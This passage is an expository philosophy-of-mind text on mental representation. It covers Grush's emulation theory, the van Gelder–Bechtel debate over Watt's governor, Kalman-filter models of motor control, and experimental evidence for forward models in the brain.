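On Egan's view, some glosses are better than others, so a scientist cannot choose any gloss she likes. Describing the sum as rent, for example, would not help anyone understand a monkey. But more than one gloss may be useful. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a state in a frog's brain means *frog food* or *small, dark, moving thing*. If content is a gloss, a biologist studying why frogs thrive in ponds can use the first description and a physiologist studying how their eyes work can use the second, and there may be no further fact for them to disagree about.

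This is a plausible description of much scientific practice. As a general theory of content, it would face Haugeland's argument that not all meaning can be derived, because a theorist's purposes already have content. Egan can avoid this problem by restricting her view to the states that computational theories describe, such as those of cells in the monkey's cortex, and leaving ordinary thoughts aside. But then the view does not explain why the woman's thought about the fox is false, which it is whether or not a scientist would find it useful to describe it that way.

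### Letting the system choose

Realists reply that the rest of the nervous system can do the selecting that critics attribute to the observer. *Time Is of the Essence*, a review of neural codes, explains "interpretation" as the way a nervous system uses its own activity to achieve some function. Only differences in activity that affect the system count as part of a code. Similarly, *Time-domain brain* defines a distinction as any difference in neural activity that switches the system's internal states or its behaviour.

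This works well for the signal's end of a correlation. Suppose the neuron that fires twice in four time slots sends its output to a cell that responds only when the two spikes fall in neighbouring slots, as they do in three of the six possible patterns. If the patterns are equally likely, an experimenter who records them all finds 2.6 bits, but the second cell's response distinguishes only two groups and so preserves only 1 bit. An experimenter who only counts spikes misses that bit too, because the count is always two. The second cell would divide the patterns into the same two groups whatever the experimenters chose to measure, and even if they measured nothing.

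It is harder for the system to fix which variable the spikes stand for. Suppose the second cell makes an animal run, and the spikes fall in neighbouring slots when a hawk casts a certain pattern of light on the animal's retina. One can trace every effect of the spikes, from the second cell to the muscles, without learning whether they stand for the hawk, for danger or for the pattern of light, because the effects inside the animal are the same on all three descriptions. The metal strip in a thermostat also affects a heater, so having an effect cannot by itself make a state a representation.

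Use can therefore replace some of the observer's choices without replacing all of them. The way the system works can determine how finely to divide a signal, which past events to combine with it and which occasions to treat alike. The remaining choice is what the state is about. To replace that choice, a realist needs to identify a kind of use in which the system employs the state to deal with one thing in particular, and to explain that use without relying on an interpreter, inside or outside the head, who already knows what the state is about.

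## What does Grush mean by using something to stand for something else?

A chess player can check whether a move is safe by trying it on a spare board before making it in the game. Rick Grush thinks the spare board represents the game because she uses it as a substitute for the game. He set out this view in *The Architecture of Representation* (1997). *Representation 1*, a set of lecture slides by the philosopher William Bechtel, quotes his definition, which Grush gives only "in very rough terms". On this definition, a representation is a model of a target that a system uses off-line, or disconnected from the target, to try out possible actions and assess their likely consequences without performing them.

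Bechtel's slides also list four claims that Grush makes for his theory:

1. Whether a physical thing is a representation depends on how a system uses it, and not on causation, information or a lawful relation to what it represents.
2. Brains contain genuine representations, so it is false that only external symbols can represent.
3. These inner representations are real ones, unlike what Grush calls "farcical pseudo-representations".
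4. The theory sharply distinguishes behaviour that is genuinely cognitive from behaviour that is merely complex and adaptive.

On Grush's account, whether something is a representation depends on how it is used. A theorist could accept this and still think that information helps determine what the representation is about.

Grush uses the term "pseudo-representations" for such things as attractors, the patterns that a network's activity tends to settle into, and principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. Researchers studying artificial neural networks often look for content in them. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998) cites Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of the units in the middle of a network as an example. A principal component is a statistical summary that a researcher calculates, and the network may do nothing with it. Still, Grush's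 label seems too harsh to apply in every case. If a network varied its activity along one of these directions to try out actions, that activity would pass his own test.

### Two chessboards

Grush explains the difference between presentation and representation with two chessboards, one for following a game and one for trying out moves. To fill in the details, suppose the official board is in another city. A friend there phones after every move, and the player copies the move onto a board in her kitchen. The kitchen board is a presentation, Grush's word for something a system uses to carry current information about a target it is linked to. If the friend misreports a rook's move, the kitchen board shows the rook in the wrong place.

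The player keeps a trial board beside the kitchen board and sets it up to match. She moves her knight on the trial board, makes the best reply she can find for her opponent and looks at the result. Then she puts the pieces back and tries a bishop. The trial board is a representation in Grush's sense. If she has thirty possible moves and tries them all, she will set up thirty positions, and at most one of them will come about when she makes her next move.

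While the knight stands on its new square on the trial board, the knight in the game has not moved, so by Dretske's definition the trial board can't carry the information that it has. But the board isn't misrepresenting the game either, because the player is using it to find out where the pieces would be if she moved the knight, not where they are now. It is accurate if moving the knight would lead to that position. If she sets it up with an extra pawn, it is wrong, and she may lose the game because she expects that pawn to protect her king. Cummins's chess program makes the same kind of mistake.

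An informational theorist might object that the trial board still carries information about how the game stood a few minutes ago, when the player copied the position, and, given the rules of chess, perhaps also about where each move would lead. This seems right, so Bechtel's summary, on which presentations carry information about their targets and representations do not, is too strong unless it concerns only current information. But a photograph of the kitchen board, taken as the player copied the position, would carry the same information, and it would not be a place to try out moves unless somebody used it as one. The two boards also have different uses. The kitchen board has failed if it does not show her opponent's next move, while the trial board can keep showing the old position without failing until she finishes her analysis.

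A more serious worry is that the player intends the trial board to stand for the game, whereas Grush has to describe a use that does not depend on anyone's intentions. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on work by Grush and the philosopher Andy Clark, quotes his 1997 attempt. He writes that cognitive agents are exactly those that "can selectively couple" either to the real environment or to a model of it, in order to reason about what would happen if they acted.

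The part of the brain that selects actions would sometimes send its commands to an inner model instead of to the muscles. The model, which Grush calls an emulator, would respond roughly as the body and its surroundings would have, and its response would affect which action the animal took. No part of this arrangement has to think of the model as a model. The word "reason" in Grush's formula does need replacing, since representations are supposed to explain reasoning. But he could instead describe the process, in which the brain runs several commands through the model and carries out the one with the best result.

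This also gives Grush an answer to how use could direct a state at one thing in particular. The model receives commands that could have gone to the body, so it takes the body's place in a circuit. A metal strip in a thermostat affects a heater, but it does not take the place of anything. A further difficulty is whether taking a thing's place is enough to make the model about that thing, rather than about something else that would behave the same way.

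### What off-line use and counterfactual use each add

Trying out a move involves both off-line use and counterfactual use. They usually go together, but either can occur without the other.

The neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic studied animals that saw a signal indicating which way to move but had to wait before moving. Individual neurons stayed active throughout the delay and then promptly returned to their normal level. This looks like off-line use, which lets a system deal with something it can no longer detect, because the animal had to rely on memory during the delay. The neurons kept the indicated direction available until the animal needed it, but they did not simulate what would happen if the animal moved left instead of right. A player whose telephone line has gone dead uses her kitchen board in much the same way if she leaves the pieces where they are and relies on them.

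Suppose a car has a display that shows how much farther the car would go if the driver kept using fuel at the present rate. The display is about what would happen, but it depends from moment to moment on how much fuel is in the tank and how fast the engine is burning it. To learn how far the car would go at a lower speed, the driver has to slow down. This kind of counterfactual use can warn her about her current course, but it does not let her compare that course with others she has not taken.

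Both let a system make mistakes with little harm. The chess player can sacrifice her queen on the trial board, see that it was a blunder and put the queen back. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002) describes the same procedure for movement, in which the brain runs its model off-line, assesses the outcome of each possible plan and then chooses one.

Ordinarily no system uses the temperature of Grush's mug of coffee for anything. If the mug's owner touches it to find out whether the coffee is still too hot to drink, its surface becomes a presentation for her, but not yet a representation. Now suppose she wonders whether a saucer on top would keep her coffee warm. She fills an identical mug with hot water, covers it with a saucer and feels it ten minutes later. The mug of water now represents the mug of coffee, although its surface carries no more information than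 if she had left it there by accident. On Grush's account, then, a thing's status can change with its use even when its physical properties stay the same. That is unusual for a property that is supposed to explain behaviour, but no stranger than a stone becoming a doorstop when someone uses it to hold a door open.

### Does Watt's governor represent the speed of the engine?

Most control systems never try anything out. The standard example in this debate is the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine. An engine needs to drive its machines at a steady speed, but it speeds up when somebody disconnects a machine and slows down when somebody connects one. Watt attached a vertical spindle to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that carried metal balls. When the engine ran faster, the spindle turned faster and the arms swung up and out. A linkage then partly closed the steam valve, which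 slowed the engine. When the engine ran too slowly, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that the governor contains no representations and that minds might work in a similar way. He described it with an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the vertical:

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt.

Here ω is the speed of the engine, *n* is a gearing constant, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is a constant for friction in the hinges. The equation gives the acceleration of the angle. The spinning spindle drives the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction slows them.

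At a steady speed, the arms do not move relative to the spindle, so the acceleration and friction terms are zero and (*n*ω)² cos θ = *g*/*l*. If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60° when it turns 60 times a minute. One can then work out the speed accurately from the angle, so one might say that the angle represents the speed.

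Van Gelder gave four reasons for not treating the angle of the governor's arms as a representation of speed. One is that people explain the governor well without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that the word doesn't matter. The speed of a flywheel cannot open or close a valve directly. The arms convert the speed into an angle, which a linkage can transmit, and anyone who missed this would not understand why the governor works. Van Gelder also argues that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but points out that the valve uses the angle, and that Watt designed the governor so that it could.

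Van Gelder then denies that there is even a correlation, because the angle lags behind the speed except when the engine runs steadily. If the spindle suddenly went from 50 turns a minute to 60, the arms would still be at 44° for an instant, and would still be affecting the valve. Bechtel does not see this as an objection. Representations are supposed to be able to misrepresent, and in that instant the arms would be representing the earlier speed instead of the current one.

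Bechtel's slides also mention a reply by Nielsen, who solves van Gelder's equation for the speed:

ω = (1/*n*) √[(d²θ/dt² + *r* dθ/dt + (*g*/*l*) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ)].

The speed at any moment therefore follows exactly from the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration. This helps Bechtel less than it seems to, because on his account a representation needs a user, and the linkage sets the valve according to the angle alone. A physicist could extract information about the engine from the arms' acceleration, but the linkage doesn't use it. The better reply is to allow that the angle can be wrong for a while.

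Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest. He thought the notion of representation was too simple to describe the relationship between engine speed and arm angle, which continuously determine each other. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another while also affecting it. For example, a sailor who steers by a compass changes its reading every time she turns the boat, but the compass still shows the boat's heading.

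Bechtel seems to be right that the valve uses information that the arms carry. A psychology blogger who had long admired van Gelder's argument conceded in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might be right about the governor, though not that cognition needs internal representations. Grush's distinction allows a third position, that the arm angle carries information for the valve, as Bechtel says, but represents nothing, as van Gelder says. According to *Representations in the Brain*, a draft lecture by Bechtel, Grush classifies states of the visual system that respond to what is in front of the eyes as presentations. By the same reasoning, the arm angle is a presentation, because the governor cannot disconnect its arms from the engine and use them to simulate what would happen if the valve were half closed.

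Part of the dispute is then about the word "representation". The rest is about whether anything important depends on the distinction Grush draws. In his slides, Bechtel accepts that his own account makes representations almost ubiquitous, since every control system needs information about what it controls, and that they are therefore not distinctive of cognition. He adds that neuroscientists do use the word this way. Ramsey's worry that "representation" might come to mean little more than "inner cause" does not quite apply to Bechtel's account, because many inner causes, such as the opening of a single ion channel, are not signals that a controller uses to regulate something. But on this account the claim that brains represent would no longer be very interesting, because any brain that controls a body would have to represent.

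### Perception and skilled action

A woman who sees a fox at dusk and takes it for a dog is a standard example of misrepresentation. This is awkward for Grush's test, which counts her visual state as a presentation rather than a representation as long as it only responds to the animal in front of her.

Grush can describe her mistake, because presentations can be wrong, as the kitchen board was about the rook. But something has to determine what a presentation must match to be right. The player's intentions settle this for the kitchen board, but Grush's definition doesn't settle it for the woman's visual state, because the definition concerns trying out actions. He could borrow an answer from Dretske or Millikan, but he would then face their difficulties with *dog* and *dog or fox*. A better reply is that she does more than look. Suppose she considers walking past the hedge, expects the dog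 to bark and decides to go round by the gate. The state that stands for a dog in this rehearsal is a representation by Grush's test, and it is wrong because foxes do not behave as she expects dogs to. It is unclear how far this helps with an animal that simply runs when it sees a predator.

Bechtel objects that Grush draws the line between presentation and representation too sharply. In *Representations in the Brain*, he grants that evolution took an important step when animals became able to maintain and use inner states after losing contact with the things those states concerned. But in his view, both before and after that step, something in the animal stands in for something else and helps the animal coordinate its behaviour with that thing. His slides suggest that presentations might be the building blocks of representations, which would be presentations taken off-line. A causal connection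 could then help explain what the off-line state is about.

Grush could accept most of this suggestion. His distinction is between two uses, and one vehicle can have both. The player, for example, might try out moves on the same board she uses to follow the game, as long as she puts the pieces back afterwards. If a vehicle had both uses, the history of its on-line use might explain why an off-line pattern of firing stands for dogs rather than cats. But Grush cannot accept that the on-line use by itself makes the vehicle a representation.

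Defenders of an action-oriented view of the brain press the objection further. They hold that perceptual states represent the world mainly in terms of what the animal can do about it, so one should expect to find representations guiding an action while it happens. The brain of somebody catching a ball has to keep track of where the ball is going and where the hand should be, and it has no time to rehearse. Bechtel makes the related point that brains need stand-ins only for what matters to the task, not complete models of their surroundings. Grush's best reply is that "presentation" already describes such states, because it implies that they carry information about the ball and that the brain uses this information to guide the hand. If "representation" adds nothing to that, neuroscientists would lose only a familiar word by giving it up, though they would have to give it up for much of what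 they now describe.

A toy robot causes more trouble for this reply. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, retells Philip Johnson-Laird's description of the robot, which Christopher Longuet-Higgins made. It moves about on a table and rings a bell at the edge, although it has no sensor for edges. Its main wheels drive two small wheels, which move a piece of sandpaper around underneath it. The paper has the same shape as the table, and the small wheels' position on the paper always corresponds to the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel hits a ridge around the paper's edge, it closes a circuit and rings the bell.

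The sandpaper looks like a map, and the robot responds to it because it cannot detect the edge itself. Keijzer treats it as an example of internal modelling, which he thinks is the notion of representation that traditional cognitive science needs. Yet the robot never uses the paper to try out a movement before making it. Its wheels connect the paper to its actual movements, so by Grush's definition the position on the paper is a presentation. Suppose an engineer added a lever that lifted the main wheels off the table and let them spin. The robot could then "drive" forward half a metre without moving, and the bell would ring if driving that far would have taken it over the edge. Only then would the sandpaper be a representation in Grush's sense. It seems odd that a lever should make so much difference when the paper had the right shape and the robot depended on it all along. In Grush's defence,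 the lever gives the robot a new ability, to find out about places it has not reached. This shows that off-line use is important, but not that representation requires it.

His slides add a smaller objection. A controller needs a goal, such as the temperature a heating system should maintain, and a setting of 20°C seems to be about a temperature. But the goal is not part of the model, so presumably Grush would not count it as a representation. If the same were true of people, somebody's plan to reach the gate would contain representations of the field and the dog but not of her aim. Perhaps she also represents the aim when she rehearses the walk in her mind and imagines arriving. But the heating system never rehearses reaching its target temperature, so the target would still not count as a representation.

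### How Grush widened the account

In *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), Clark and Grush defended what they called minimal robust representationalism. They accepted much of the robotics and dynamical modelling that had made other researchers sceptical about representations, and tried to show that this work left room for a modest kind of representation. According to *Computational Thinkers*, such a defence must show that the notion of an internal representation is not trivial, that identifying such representations helps explain something, and that they matter to a good deal of biological cognition and not just a small part of it.

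The minimal example is skilled reaching. People correct a fast reach before signals from the arm could be of use, and a natural explanation is that the brain uses an emulator to predict those signals. The emulator has identifiable states that stand in for things such as the angle of the elbow. The 1997 definition requires the brain to be trying something out, but the emulator works during a real movement, when the brain need not be doing so. It qualifies as a representation because it substitutes for a signal that has not arrived, and because the brain can disconnect it from the movement and use it for imagining.

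Being able to go off-line is a weaker requirement than being in use off-line, and in some cases it gives a more natural answer. For example, a spare chessboard does not obviously stop representing the game whenever the player looks up from it. But ability comes in degrees and can depend on other parts of the system. If an injury destroyed only the mechanism that disconnects a person's emulator from her muscles, the emulator could no longer go off-line, but it would guide her reaching exactly as before. It would be strange to say that it had stopped representing her elbow.

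The slides discuss a predictor that can never run separately and always works just ahead of an action. According to the slides, it might be a representation, but we need a reason to say that its states stand in for something and do not merely carry information about it. One possible reason is that during reaching, the brain responds to the predictor's output in place of feedback from the arm, before the real feedback arrives. The arms of Watt's governor do not replace a signal in this way, because the governor's valve responds to an actual effect of the engine's speed.

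*In defense of some "cartesian" assumption concerning the brain and its operation* (2003) applies this idea to sensorimotor control in general. In it, Grush replies to philosophers who had concluded from work on robots, bodies and dynamical systems that the mind is not in the brain, or that cognition needs no representations. He argues that both conclusions depend on the assumption that the brain controls movement by closed-loop control, in which each command is a response to feedback, as in the governor. On his account, nervous systems also run inner models alongside the body. These models give faster feedback during a movement, and can run off-line to produce imagery and evaluate possible outcomes.

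One of Grush's targets is John Haugeland's argument that the brain is not a separate component of cognitive activity. Roughly, Haugeland thought that a system divides into components where relatively little passes between its parts, and that far too much passes between brain, body and world for the boundary to fall at the skull. An emulator weakens the argument because it lets the brain carry on for a time without most of that exchange. The reply works only for tasks in which brains use emulators. If a task involves only closed loops, the reply does not weaken Haugeland's argument or van Gelder's.

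In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) again has the models running on-line during movement and off-line for imagery. The later work thus finds representations in much of the skilled action that the 1997 definition seemed to exclude. It still excludes the governor, which contains no model, and it reduces the disagreement with Bechtel. But it also makes it harder to draw a sharp line between cognition and merely adaptive behaviour, since the same circuit may both smooth a reach and support planning. The *Computational Thinkers* slides call this "soft continuity", meaning that an existing mechanism makes new things possible when it is used off-line.

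### Can people plan and imagine without stand-ins?

Van Gelder's followers can accept everything so far and still deny that brains contain representations in Grush's sense. Grush's strict definition even helps them, because, as Keijzer points out, if representing requires internal modelling, the many inner states that merely co-vary with the environment are no evidence against a non-representational theory of cognition. Keijzer recommends a different vocabulary for the inner states that dynamical theories describe, because these states play a different role from the models of traditional cognitive science.

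Some behaviour that seems to need a model can be produced without one. In Keijzer's example, a person can usually find her way through a city without an inner map by recognising a few places where she has to turn and following the street in between. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that coped with real surroundings better than their predecessors because he left out the central model. Habit can also replace foresight. A chess player who knows an opening by heart may play ten good moves without trying any of them out first.

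It is harder to see how this could work when a person has to choose between actions she has never performed, in a place where she isn't present. Clark and Josefa Toribio call such problems "representation-hungry". If the woman at the edge of the field wonders what the way round by the gate will be like after heavy rain, nothing in front of her shows the answer. Morgan (2013) observes in *Representations gone mental* that non-representational models have succeeded best with fairly simple sensorimotor skills, and that it isn't clear whether they will extend to reasoning and planning. This fairly describes the evidence he considered, but it isn't an argument that the models can't extend to reasoning and planning.

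One reply is that the stand-ins are outside the head. People plan with diagrams, lists and conversations, and a chess player can try out moves on a spare board instead of working them all out in her head. Grush can accept such cases, since on his view a board counts as a representation just as a pattern of neural firing does. But good players can also play blindfold, working out the consequences of moves with no board in sight. An external board cannot explain this ability, although having used one may explain how they learned it.

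Another reply is that somebody who imagines a knight's move partly re-enacts what she does when she sees one, rather than inspecting a substitute for the board. Grush need not disagree, because he doesn't require a picture in the head or anything that resembles a sentence. *In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) argues that objections to representation are usually objections to some particular property that theorists have given representations. If the re-enactment unfolds as the real move would, and the player chooses her move because of how it turns out, then the re-enactment does what the trial board does.

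Clark and Grush require identifiable states that stand in for particular aspects of the target. Without this requirement, an opponent could fairly object that any process in the head that led to a sensible choice would count as a stand-in. If one part of a chess player's brain activity stands in for the knight during her analysis, interfering with it should change her conclusions about what the knight can do while leaving many of her other conclusions unchanged. Neither a memorised opening nor brain activity in which no part corresponded to the knight would behave this way.

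If equations could describe all this activity as completely as they describe the governor, the sceptic would ask what calling some of it a representation adds. The *Computational Thinkers* slides answer that knowing that one unit in a simple network stands for the angle of the elbow explains why it connects to other units as it does. It also shows what quite different networks could have in common if they did the same job, and suggests which other circuits might need the same information. These are good reasons to keep the notion of representation, but they do not favour Grush's use of it over Bechtel's, because knowing that the angle of the governor's arms corresponds to the speed of the engine also explains why Watt connected them to the valve.

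According to the slides, the brain might turn out to contain no stand-ins that it can disconnect. People would still think about absent things, but without inner representations of the kind Grush describes, and someone would have to explain how. His second claim, that the brain contains representations, therefore depends on what neuroscientists find there.

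## How does an emulator let a nervous system act on a stand-in?

An emulator has to respond to motor commands as the body would. Similarly, a spare chessboard is useful for trying out moves because its pieces respond to a move as the pieces in the game would. Grush took the emulator design from control engineering and described it in detail in 2004.

### Feed-forward and feedback control

In control engineering, the plant is the thing being controlled, and the controller is whatever sends it commands. When someone reaches for a cup, the plant is her arm, including the sensors in its muscles and joints, and the controller is the part of her brain that commands the muscles. The arm turns commands into movements, which engineers call a forward mapping because it runs from causes to effects. The controller has to solve the inverse problem of finding commands that will achieve a given goal.

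In feed-forward control, the controller works out nearly the whole series of commands before the movement begins, and the senses help only with small adjustments at the end. In feedback control, the controller keeps comparing where the arm is with where it should be. As Campbell, Lin and Krapp explain in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (2025), a typical feedback controller subtracts the sensed state from the desired state and sends a command that reduces the difference. Watt's governor uses this kind of closed-loop control.

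Feed-forward control needs a sophisticated controller and works badly if somebody jogs the arm. Feedback control can correct for a jog, but its information is always out of date. Cameron, de la Malla and López-Moliner (2014), in *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information*, estimate that signals from the muscles and joints are delayed by about 50 to 60 milliseconds and visual signals by 100 to 120 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre a second travels at least 10 centimetres in the time it takes to see where it was. A controller relying on such old information would tend to overshoot and then overcorrect, as people do with a shower that responds slowly to the tap.

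Pseudo-closed-loop control avoids the delay. The controller sends its command to the arm and a duplicate, called an efference copy, to the emulator. The emulator's output has the same form as the signal from the arm's sensors. Because the emulator is inside the brain, this mock signal can arrive before the real one, and the controller uses it as feedback. Masao Ito first proposed in 1970 that brains use emulators to control movement, and he suggested that these emulators were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

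### What is inside an emulator?

An emulator could be a lookup table. The brain would store past commands and how the arm responded to each, then find the closest match for each new command. The table would have to be enormous. If an arm had three joints, each at one of ten angles and receiving one of ten commands, there would be a million combinations.

Grush instead assumes that the brain's emulators are articulated, meaning that they have a part for each important variable of the plant and that these parts affect one another as the variables do. For example, one group of neurons might fire faster as the elbow angle increases, and excite another group that corresponds to the arm's inertia. When the arm straightens, it becomes harder to swing, and the second group fires faster because the first does. Grush says that only evidence can settle which kind of emulator brains have.

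For quick feedback, either kind will do. The difference matters more for the claim that brains contain representations, because Clark and Grush require identifiable states that stand in for particular things, such as the angle of the elbow. A lookup table could take the place of the whole arm without any part of it taking the place of the elbow. (Whether having matching parts also makes a model *about* the arm is a further question.)

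Either kind of emulator must also be able to learn. Limbs grow and muscles weaken, so the same command may produce a different movement a year later. Engineers call this plant drift. An emulator that could not adjust to it would still model the arm as it used to be, and its predictions would gradually become less accurate.

### Combining a prediction with a reading

Muscles twitch and people bump into things, so even a good emulator's estimate will drift from the arm's actual state unless it is corrected. The sensors could correct it, but they are noisy as well as late. Grush therefore adds a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a system's state by combining an imperfect prediction with an imperfect measurement.

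Grush's example is a ship's navigation team tracking the ship's position on a map. The team predicts where the ship should be now from its last estimate, the engine speed and the rudder angle. It then takes bearings on landmarks or stars and moves the estimate some of the way towards the position they indicate. It should move the estimate most of the way if the currents are unpredictable and the bearings are good, but only a little if the sea is calm and the bearings are poor. The next prediction starts from this corrected estimate. Real navigators use judgement to decide how far to move the estimate, and Grush doesn't think that brains need to do this optimally either.

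For a hand that moves along a line and stays put unless commanded to move, the two steps are:

- **Prediction:** *x*′ = *x* + *u*
- **Correction:** *x*ₙₑw = *x*′ + *K*(*z* − *x*′)

Here *x* is the previous estimate of the hand's position, *u* is the commanded move, *x*′ is the predicted position and *z* is the sensor's reading. *K* is called the gain. It is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much of the gap between reading and prediction to correct. The best value depends on the variance of each source, which is its average squared error:

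*K* = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensor variance).

Suppose the hand's estimated position is 10 and the brain commands a move of 2. The prediction is 12, but the sensor reading is 13. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the reading has a variance of 3, the gain is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The new estimate is 12 + 0.25 × (13 − 12) = 12.25. Its variance is 0.75, so it is more reliable than either the prediction or the reading.

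If the variances were swapped, the gain would be 0.75 and the estimate 12.75. Ordinary feedback control and pseudo-closed-loop control are special cases of the same circuit. In ordinary feedback control the gain is 1, so the estimate always equals the reading. In pseudo-closed-loop control the gain is 0, so the estimate would stay at 12 whatever the reading.

### Running the circuit off-line

To run this circuit off-line, the brain must set the gain to 0 and stop its commands from reaching the muscles. Suppose the hand is resting at 12.25 and a cup is at 17. The brain sends the emulator a command to move by 2, and the emulator's state changes to 14.25, well short of the cup. The brain then tries a move of 5 from the same starting point and gets 17.25, which is close enough to grasp the cup. It can now send the second command to the arm, which has not moved yet.

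Both changes are necessary. If the gain were still 0.25, sensors still measuring the hand at 12.25 would pull the imagined position back from 14.25 to 13.75. If the gain were 0 but the command still reached the muscles, the person would make a real movement without using her senses.

The brain also has to reset the emulator to 12.25 before it tries the second move, or the emulator would end up at 19.25. So something must store the starting position, and something must also decide when to imagine and what to try. Grush leaves these jobs to memory and what he calls executive processes, and points out that any theory of imagery needs them.

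Without correction from the senses, errors also build up. Suppose each move adds 0.25 to the variance of the estimate, and corrections keep that variance at 0.75 while the circuit is on-line. After ten imagined moves in a row, the variance would be 3.25. An emulator good enough to smooth a reach may therefore be a poor guide to a long series of actions.

### Do brains predict during movement?

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested whether people keep track of an unseen hand by combining predictions with sensory feedback. Eight men each made 300 slow movements to the left or right while gripping a handle. In each trial, the man saw his arm for two seconds before the light went out. He then moved his hand up to 30 centimetres in the dark, stopping when he heard a tone. During the movement, the handle pushed his hand forwards or backwards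 with a force of 3 newtons, or did not push at all. He then used a trackball with his other hand to move a cursor to where he thought his thumb was.

On average, the men overestimated how far their hands had moved. The overestimate grew with the duration of the movement, peaked at 0.9 centimetres at about one second, and then gradually shrank for longer movements. The assisting force increased it and the resisting force reduced it, but Grush reports the same rise and fall in all three conditions. The variance of the men's judgements also grew for about a second and then levelled off.

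A Kalman filter can explain this pattern. Because the men had just seen their arms, their predictions were reliable at first and the gain was low. In the numerical example, the gain is only 0.08 on the first move when the hand starts from an exactly known position, and it rises towards 0.25 as uncertainty builds up. A small bias in the predictions can therefore accumulate for a while before sensory corrections limit it. Models based only on commands or only on the senses did not reproduce the pattern.

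Wolpert and colleagues knew that people tend to overestimate how far their arms have moved, so they made the model's emulator exaggerate the effect of force. The model therefore did not predict that the men would overestimate. The better evidence for it is that the same exaggeration also accounts for the rise and fall of the overestimate and for the effects of the two pushes.

Cameron and colleagues offer a rival explanation that uses no efference copy. Signals from the muscles and joints reach the brain some 40 to 50 milliseconds before visual signals do. In the dark, the brain relies more on the faster signals, so its estimate of the hand's position shifts forwards. They also cite an experiment by Gritsenko and colleagues in which people made similar errors whether they moved their own arms or a machine moved them, which involves no motor command to copy. This is a serious challenge to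 the usual reading of Wolpert's result, but it isn't decisive. When Gritsenko's participants stopped and reported where their hands were, as Wolpert's had, they *under*estimated the distance, so the two experiments may not have measured the same thing. A theory based on delays also has to explain why the error would last after the hand has stopped and both signals reflect its final position.

Grush also cites other experiments as evidence for prediction. Mehta and Schaal had people balance a pole and briefly blocked their view of it. Their movements suggested that they were using something like a Kalman filter. In a 1992 study of monkeys, Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg looked at neurons in the parietal cortex that respond to a stimulus in one part of the visual field. Some of these neurons began to fire when the monkey was about to make an eye movement that would bring a stimulus there.

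Brain injuries provide another kind of evidence. According to *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, people with damage to the cerebellum often reach in the wrong direction or oscillate, and they cannot adapt effectively to new but predictable demands. Yet they correct their movements about as well as other people when an experimenter disturbs the feedback. We would expect this pattern if the injury had damaged an emulator but spared the feedback loop.

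*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* contrasts the traditional view, on which a separate, special-purpose module in the brain makes the predictions, with a newer view, on which a predictive model is itself the core machinery of perception and action. Grush's circuit fits the traditional view, since it sends commands to the emulator and the body separately. If the newer view is right, it is less obvious that a brain could stop making predictions and still make corrections.

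### Prediction without movement

In everyday speech, people both predict what they will hear and correct themselves as they speak, so it is hard to tell which they learn from. Parrell, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation*, separated the two by having people plan a word without saying it. A word appeared on a screen, and people normally read it aloud while hearing their own voices through headphones. On some trials the word turned red after 200 milliseconds, and they had to keep silent. At about the time they would have spoken, they heard a recording of themselves from the previous trial, in which the researchers had raised or lowered a resonance that helps distinguish one vowel from another.

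People who hear their own vowels shifted in one direction usually shift their next ones slightly in the other. In one experiment, they learned to do this even from words they had planned to say but never said. The difference between the effects of raising and lowering the resonance was 8.5 mels (a unit of perceived pitch) when people had spoken, and 2.6 mels when they had planned to speak and stopped. This conflicts with one prominent theory, on which people learn from the corrective commands they issue while speaking and so should learn nothing from an unspoken word. In a second experiment, people knew in advance that they were only going to listen, and there was no reliable difference.

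The most natural explanation is that planning a word is enough to predict how it will sound. If so, the emulator may not need a copy of the final command to the muscles. *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* argues that when people reach, a prediction based on the command the brain actually sends also contributes to where they feel their hand is. Both could be true, since the brain could make predictions at more than one stage.

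Although nobody spoke on the silent trials, the experiment does not show that people use an emulator off-line in Grush's sense. The participants were predicting a sound due at that moment, and the mismatch between the prediction and a real sound changed how they spoke afterwards, so the Kalman gain was not 0. They also were not comparing different words to see which would sound best.

### Is there really a model in the brain?

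Some researchers reject the whole approach. In *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, Mangalam (2025) argues that decades of research have failed to find internal models in the nervous system, and that the theory is close to unfalsifiable because researchers can fit a model to almost any behaviour after observing it. He also argues that a model needs an interpreter, which leads to a regress of interpreters inside the head. In his view, movement emerges from continuous interaction between an organism and its surroundings.

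The controller in Grush's circuit responds to the emulator's output just as it responds to signals from the arm, so the regress is not a problem for the circuit.

The charge of flexibility has more force. Wolpert and colleagues adjusted their model to fit a known bias, and some evidence that once seemed to support forward models is now disputed. The brain responds less to sights and sounds produced by a person's own actions, and for many years the standard explanation was that a forward model cancels the expected sensation. *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex* reports that this explanation now has three rivals. According to one, the brain activates the relevant sensory areas in advance, so the response to the stimulus stands out less.

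But particular versions of the theory can fail. Wolpert and colleagues predicted that in people who have lost feeling in their limbs, the overestimation would keep growing instead of peaking, and that people without a working forward model would underestimate. Parrell's silent trials might have produced no learning. Mangalam is right that a good fit between a model and behaviour doesn't show that the brain contains the model. Direct evidence of an articulated emulator, with a part for each variable of the arm, would be much more convincing than anything described so far.

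### What does it take to imagine a movement?

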